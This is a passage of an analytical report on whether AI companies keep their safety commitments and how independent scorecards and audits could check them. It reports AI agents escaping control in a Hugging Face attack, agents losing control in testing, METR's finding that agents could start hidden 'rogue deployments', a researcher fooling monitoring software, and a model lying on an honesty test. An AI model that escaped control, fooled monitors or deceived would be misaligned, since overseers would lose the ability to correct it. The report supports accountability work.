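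Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow their safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three reasons: most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standardised external audits exist. Stelling and colleagues add that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company kept them.

### The White House pledges

The best systematic evidence concerns an older set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on whether they had kept eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen of the companies made these commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, protect model weights, and label AI-generated images and sound.

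The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. For the promise to protect model weights, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it ran a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 supported a yes. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

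OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic had 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments, largely because the commitments were ambiguous, so this lead means little. The gap between the leading companies and the average is much more convincing.

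A zero in this study can mean that a company broke a promise or that outsiders couldn't verify whether it kept it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing would score the same as a company with no security. Some secrecy is reasonable here, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

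Some points are also weak evidence that a company does what it committed to. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling images and sound, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Labelling accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a company with nothing to label starts with a score of 13%. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

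All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway, so the study can't establish how much the commitments changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed what they did.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they required companies to produce a document by a set date. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit watchdog, found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of their promise.

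Companies failed this demanding test to very different degrees. Meta had published a framework, while Mistral had not. xAI published a draft in February 2025. It consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's later monitoring. xAI published a more complete version in August, six months late.

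### Disputes over released models

xAI's August framework included a clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher responds that the danger of losing control may be greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which at 49% was just within the limit. Unless the framework exempted coding models, xAI broke its promise with the earlier release, and outsiders could tell because it had published a number.

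The dispute with Google is harder to settle. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the Deep Think update, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.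 If Google ran the extra evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders can't verify that.

OpenAI has faced two similar accusations under SB 53, California's law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required additional safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

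*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no sign of this in its tests, but it called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

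The accusation in September was simpler. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three for each danger. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), it then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

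OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law, and it pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of the models, as the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, however, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI's answer doesn't cover one of the four dangers. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case outsiders can't verify that it kept its promise to assess the models. But Forlini reports that it had also committed to publishing the assessments, and by mid-September it hadn't.

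The Midas Project, which looks for violations, raised all four of these cases. The cases are good evidence of the kinds of disputes that arise, but they don't show how often companies keep their commitments.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) confirmed on 30 September that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law. In November, the office sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, not over the missing tiers.

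The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

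According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company added that it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs may matter to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true, which the court has yet to decide.

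California based its case against OpenAI on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). SB 53, the state's first AI safety law, didn't cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to check companies' claims.

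### Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026 without having declared that a model required it to pause. By the distinction above, it revised the promise before it came due. Many critics still call the change a broken promise because of what Anthropic's staff had led people to believe.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or hold back new ones if it couldn't keep up with its own safety requirements. When a critic complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted this passage and replied that the conditions were very clear.

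Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Some said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers, a requirement Karnofsky later saw no plausible way to meet in time. According to Habryka, none of them said the commitment depended on other companies making the same one. He argues that the staff benefited from the impression that the policy was binding, because it made working at Anthropic easier to defend. Other critics say people chose jobs, or decided whether to support the company, partly because of the promise.

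Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change fundamentally, and that his own writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses from the start. One of his earlier papers suggested wording that would let a company stop following its commitments if a rival that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. He has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of who made important plans because of those promises. But he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Hubinger says he meant that the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

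The written record supports Karnofsky on two points. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy and had included an exception for careless rivals. But Anthropic removed the rule instead of using the exception, so it no longer needs a careless rival before it can lower its safeguards. Outsiders can't check what employees told Habryka in private, but Hubinger's public reply would have led most readers to think Anthropic had made a firm promise.

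Karnofsky also denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work, which is evidence that the policy is hard to change from inside the company. During that year, outsiders were relying on a commitment that the person working on it full time wanted to replace.

SB 53 made it only slightly harder for Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's separate compliance document for the law defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore drop the commitment without changing the document that the law most clearly covers.

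Even some critics think Anthropic was right to change course. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and doesn't think Anthropic should have paused just because of it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. The GovAI researchers also preferred that Anthropic change its policy openly rather than leave in place a promise it wouldn't have kept.

Because Anthropic revised its commitment openly, governments, rivals and recruits now know not to count on a pause. Had it quietly broken the commitment, they might have found out only once a dangerous model was in use. But if open revision carried no penalty, any company could take credit for a strict promise and withdraw it just before it became inconvenient. One can credit Anthropic for its candour and still trust its next promise less.

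### What makes a commitment informative

A commitment is informative if careful companies are much more likely to make it than careless ones. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones would sign a vague pledge. A signature then raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones would sign a precise pledge with outside checks and fines, a signature raises the chance to 86%.

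Five features make a pledge harder for a careless company to sign: a specific act, a date, an outside checker, a consequence for breaking it, and limits on revising it. The promises in two of the disputes above differ on most of these features.

| Feature | OpenAI: assign each new model a risk tier for four dangers | Google: evaluate again after "a material increase in performance" |
|---|---|---|
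| Specific act | Yes, four tiers for each model | Partly, because "material" has no number |
| Date | Each new model | Unclear, because it depends on which updates count |
| Outside checker | Anyone can look for published tiers, and California can investigate | Outsiders depend on Google to explain what it changed and tested |
| Cost for breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Mainly reputation, since a breach of such vague wording would be hard to prove |
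| Limits on revision | Weak: OpenAI must publish any material change and justify it | Weak: Google can rewrite its own framework |

OpenAI's promise is the stronger of the two, even though OpenAI may have broken it, because outsiders could check it. Anyone who read the published safety documents for the three releases could see that the tiers were missing. When a benchmark score jumped from 31.1% to 84.6% after Google's update, people argued about which model was running, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether Google had kept its promise.

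However, the fine for breaking its promise would be small for OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion. The maximum would be $3 million if California proved one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if a court counted each of the twelve missing tiers separately.

OpenAI's promise is also easy to revise. The company expects to update the framework as its models and the rules change, so it could remove the tiers by publishing a new version with a justification. A notice period would make the promise more informative. If Company A had to give six months' notice before weakening its policy, it couldn't drop a safeguard the week before a launch, and customers, staff and regulators would have time to object.

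## What an independent scorecard would need

Health inspectors, state governments and rating agencies published grades for other businesses long before anyone graded AI companies. Economists have studied the effects and found that the grades did not always improve those businesses.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could see the grades. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used this change to test whether restaurants improve when their customers know more.

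They had the results of every inspection from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions from across California. They estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

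The fall in illness was the most important result, because scores can also rise when inspectors become more lenient. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the data don't support crediting the grades for it. They extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found nearly the same "effect" there.

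In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion. They report a pronounced decline compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of southern California. The southern comparison is more informative because those counties also had the outbreak.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers still seem to have cared about the grades, which gave restaurants a reason to want better ones. It is unclear how much cleaner the kitchens became. Results from other cities are mixed. According to the Transparency Policy Project, public grading led to grade inflation in San Diego, and inspectors in New York scored restaurants inconsistently. But Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after New York introduced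 grades, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed two years later. Both states adjusted the figures for how sick the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment misses, and can improve a rating by turning that patient away.

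Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They followed about 1.77 million elderly people who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, rather than bypass patients alone, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. A heart attack usually puts a person in hospital whatever the state publishes, so the report cards were unlikely to change who was in this group. They then compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

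After the report cards, surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on healthier patients. Sicker patients, who had been in hospital during the previous year, did worse, and their treatment cost more. The share of them who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, against a base rate of 9.4%.

Among people who had bypass surgery, the death rate fell by about one percentage point. Anyone who looked only at the published measure would have thought the report cards were working.

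One benefit of the cards was that severely ill patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, where the care was probably better. The study also covers at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the long-run effects might be good.

AI companies can raise their scores by avoiding difficult tests. Suppose Company A tests its model for ten dangerous abilities and finds that its safeguards are adequate for seven. Company B runs only the four easiest of those tests and passes them all. If a scorecard reports the share of tests passed, out of the tests each company runs, A gets 70% and B gets 100%. If it requires all ten tests and counts a missing one as a failure, A still gets 70% but B gets 40%.

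A hospital that refuses to operate on a very sick patient may harm that patient, but a company that holds back a model because it would fail a safety test has done what the scorecard is meant to encourage. The company could still use the model internally, so a scorecard has to cover internal models too.

### Raters who measured different things

Investors use ESG ratings to compare companies' environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For credit ratings, the figure is 0.99.

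The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and worked out where the disagreement came from:

- 56% came from measuring the same thing differently. One agency might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue.
- 38% came from covering different subjects, such as including or ignoring lobbying.
- 6% came from giving the subjects different weights.

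They also found a "rater effect". An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others too, as if a good overall impression had influenced each judgment.

An AI scorecard that lets readers choose their own weights would therefore solve only a small part of the problem. Its designers would gain more by agreeing on what counts as evidence. Credit ratings agree closely partly because they all estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default. A fixed limit on risk would give AI raters a similarly clear target, but they couldn't check their estimates against thousands of past cases, as credit raters can, because the data include no AI catastrophes.

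ESG raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is largest in governance on both the AI Safety Index and the SaferAI study, so another rater would be most likely to dispute that part of the lead.

Contradictory ratings also weaken the incentive to improve. If one test rates OpenAI's models better on cheating and another rates Anthropic's better, as Gray Swan's and AISI's did, each company can advertise the result that favors it.

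### Whether a grade has changed an AI company's conduct

There is no well-documented case of an AI company changing a safety practice because of a grade. The clearest response so far is disclosure, as when Google DeepMind shared its whistleblowing policy through the Index's survey.

Several changes in practice followed a grade, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| What happened | Why a grade might be the cause | What else could explain it |
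|---|---|---|
| Meta ran more tests and described its threat models in more detail | It had received a D in the previous edition | Legal deadlines, and rivals' example |
| xAI stopped answering the survey | It had received a D in the previous edition | The Index doesn't establish a reason |
| OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 | The Index had criticised its internal use of models in July | OpenAI cited evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident |

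Some recommendations have had no visible effect. In July, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change to its pause commitment. Anthropic later voluntarily delayed a model, but it has not restored the original commitment.

In Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie measured what a worse grade cost a restaurant. Nobody has published a similar figure for AI companies. If a C instead of a B cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue, it would likely pay close attention to the Index, but most people who use a chatbot have probably never seen its developer's grade. Even well-informed customers may want different things. In a 2005 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie warned that a single grade would mean less to health insurance customers than a hygiene grade means to diners, because one customer wants the cheapest plan and another the best care.

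A scorecard's publisher could test whether grades improve companies' practices by adding indicators in stages. Suppose it picks twenty practices that no scorecard covers and starts grading companies on ten of them, chosen at random. If companies improve more on those ten than on the other ten over the next year, the grades are a likely cause. With so few companies the result would be rough, but it would be better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

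### Audits with inside access

The scorecards described so far rely mostly on public information and what companies volunteer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, much as accountants do with a company's books. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit deserves.

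| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What the audit can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some filters switched off, and limited internal information | Mainly the properties of that system, relying heavily on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | How the company handles risk more broadly, including some honest mistakes |
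| AAL-3 | Years | All models in full, with the right to investigate any area of concern | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance | Whether the company is deceiving the auditors in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

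Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might confirm that the public version of A-4 has excellent filters without learning that Company A's researchers use a version with none, or that a large customer has a less restricted one. Findings can also become outdated within days, since a company can relax a filter or connect a model to a new tool. They therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

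### METR's pilot

METR has tried a version of this at four companies. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers the danger that companies lose control of their own AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, such as how their staff used those models.

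METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

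One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But METR points out that an AI model would have to plan in written reasoning, which the company can read. If Anthropic had monitored the researcher's notes in the same way, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An outsider with only Anthropic's published framework could not have discovered either fact.

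These conclusions are about how much danger there was, and METR reached them without ranking the four companies. In that respect, the pilot is closer to a fixed standard than the Index is, though METR didn't set a limit that the companies had to meet. Participation was also voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have stayed out.

### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

Of the proposals here, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has the most detailed terms a company has offered for reviews of its own risk reports. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who carry out the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there.

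Reviewers receive a Risk Report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may not reveal confidential details, such as a model's size or cost, but they may publish any other criticism, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the passages Anthropic cut from the public version matter to any disagreement they have with the company, so readers can at least learn whether the missing text affects the argument.

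The terms have three weaknesses. First, the reviewers are entitled only to a document and some answers to follow-up questions, whereas METR could test models. Second, the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the report that outsiders can't judge its conclusions, though the trust can request a review in other cases. Third, Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is one whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. That wouldn't cover a firm that earned 80% of its income from them, though Anthropic could still reject the firm under the broader requirement that reviewers have reasons to be candid.

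Anthropic also promises a separate outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review doesn't assess whether the procedures made its models safe.

### Licensing the auditors

Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties govern all the relevant developers. These third parties would decide which companies must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

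Somebody would then need to check the third parties. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades of certificate, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. The government would approve the overseer's standards, and the overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Accreditation would be close to a licence if the law allowed only accredited auditors to do the job.

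The four arrangements differ most in how much the reviewer depends on the company.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audits | Undecided, but Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company | Undecided, but standard terms would stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor | More at each assurance level, from one system to the whole company | A summary or redacted report, while the board and sometimes regulators get the full one |
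| Accredited auditors | Undecided for the audits; companies, donors, investors and insurers would fund checks on audit quality | Probably the company, from an approved list | Depends on the assurance level | As above |
| METR's pilot | Donors support METR, whose progress report gives no financial terms for the pilot | METR and the companies negotiated agreements | Internal models and confidential information | A public report, plus a private one for each company |
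| Anthropic's external review | The policy doesn't specify | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | A nearly complete Risk Report | Anything except confidential information |

The private reports in METR's pilot come from the account of Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

### A sample scorecard

With inside access, a scorecard could show both what the evidence suggests and how good that evidence is. The example below covers only the yearly chance that somebody uses a company's models to cause a biological catastrophe. The figures, in chances per million, are invented and differ from those in earlier examples. The limit is 10, and a company passes only if the whole range of plausible estimates is below it.

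| Company | Pass or fail | Estimate and plausible range | Rank now | Rank last time | Strength of evidence | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail: over the limit | 30 (20 to 45) | 1st | 2nd | Strong: a long audit that included internal models | Worse, up from 20 |
| B | Fail: not shown to be under the limit | 60 (5 to 700) | 2nd | 1st | Weak: company documents only | Worse, up from 15 |
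| C | Fail: over the limit | 90 (50 to 160) | 3rd | 3rd | Moderate: a shorter audit of the main models | Better, down from 300 |

Company A's estimated risk rose by half, but A still overtook B to become the safest of the three because B's estimate rose more. Company C cut its estimated risk by 70% and stayed last. If the scorecard published only the ranks, A could announce that it had become the safest without disclosing that its risk had risen.

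The ranks also look more certain than they are. The only ordering the evidence supports is that A is safer than C. B's true risk could be lower than A's or higher than C's, so a careful scorecard would print B's rank as "1st to 3rd".

All three companies failed, so a scorecard that reported only pass or fail would hide C's large improvement. It also wouldn't help a customer who had to choose one of the three this month.

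Now suppose A strengthens its filters before the next edition, and auditors put its risk at 6, with a range of 4 to 9. A passes for the first time. Its rank is still first, so a reader who follows only the ranking would miss the most important change in the scorecard.

An independent scorecard would need a separate table for each danger, so a good result on one couldn't offset a bad result on another. It should also have an expiry date, and mark a result as out of date when a company changes a safeguard the result depended on.

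### What reviewers may reveal

Companies have good reasons to keep some facts from the public. A detailed description of A-4's filters would help people get around them, and a rival could copy A's training methods if A published them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict agreements. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar precautions, including six levels of secrecy and a rule that only the researchers directly involved may know about unreleased models, which they discuss by codename.

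Such rules also keep the people who know most from speaking publicly. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Companies probably wouldn't let METR in without this rule, but it means that a worried researcher can't simply say so in public.

A scorecard's publisher could reduce this problem by committing in advance to always publish the verdict, the range, the strength of the evidence, and whether withheld information affected the result. The company could correct factual errors and ask to keep technical details secret, but could not block those four items. If the company withdrew halfway through, the publisher would report that too. Under any design, readers would still have to trust reviewers to some extent about evidence they can't see themselves.

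### Reviewers who depend on the companies

A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to grade leniently. Berg and colleagues note that companies pay for their own credit ratings, which lets them shop around for a good one, whereas investors pay for ESG ratings.

Shopping for auditors makes it easier for a company to get an unsafe model passed. Suppose a company's model is unsafe, and each of three auditors has an independent 30% chance of wrongly passing it. Hiring one auditor gives the company a 30% chance of a pass, but hiring all three and publishing only the best result raises that to about 66%.

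Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and publish every completed audit. Each company's payment would depend on its revenue, not its audit result. Auditors would also have to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

This would address funding but not access. METR has donors, but it can study unreleased models only if companies allow it, and a harsh report might make them less willing next time. Only a legal right of access would fully solve this. Until auditors have one, a scorecard can at least count a refusal as missing evidence, so that a company fails on anything it won't let reviewers examine.

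### Preparing for the test

Companies will work on whatever a scorecard measures. Leslie expected health insurers to chase the criteria even if those weren't the best ones for them. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate.

The best protection against gaming is to choose measures that a company can improve only by becoming safer. A score is easy to game if Company A can raise it by writing "we take biological risks very seriously" in its framework. If the company has to stop skilled attackers from getting usable help from its models, most of the work that raises the score also protects people.

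Reviewers should publish the dangers they test for and the limit for each, but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly. Reviewers, rather than the company, should choose which models to test. They also need to look beyond what they grade, as Dranove and colleagues did when they studied everyone who had a heart attack. For example, a scorecard that grades public models should check whether companies have moved risky work to internal models.

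New questions make it harder to tell whether a company has changed. If A's filters let through 5% of last year's attacks and 8% of this year's, the filters may have become worse or the attacks may have become better. Reviewers can separate the two by running both sets of attacks on both the old and new models, at least in the year they switch sets. Some gaming will remain, because a company can always give graded dangers more attention than ungraded ones.

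### More precision than the evidence supports

An estimate of 30 in a million is partly guesswork, even though it looks like a measurement, so a scorecard should give ranges and avoid decimals. It should also have at least two teams work separately and publish how much their results differ. Berg and colleagues found a rater effect, in which a good impression of a company in one area raises its marks in another. This would be less likely if each team judged only some of the items.

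Honest ranges would often be as wide as the earlier one for A-4, from 4 to 400 in a million. For the next few years, most frontier companies might fail on most dangers because nobody could show that they were under the limit. Customers couldn't then use the scorecard to see which company met the standard, but they could see which was closest and which had let auditors check.
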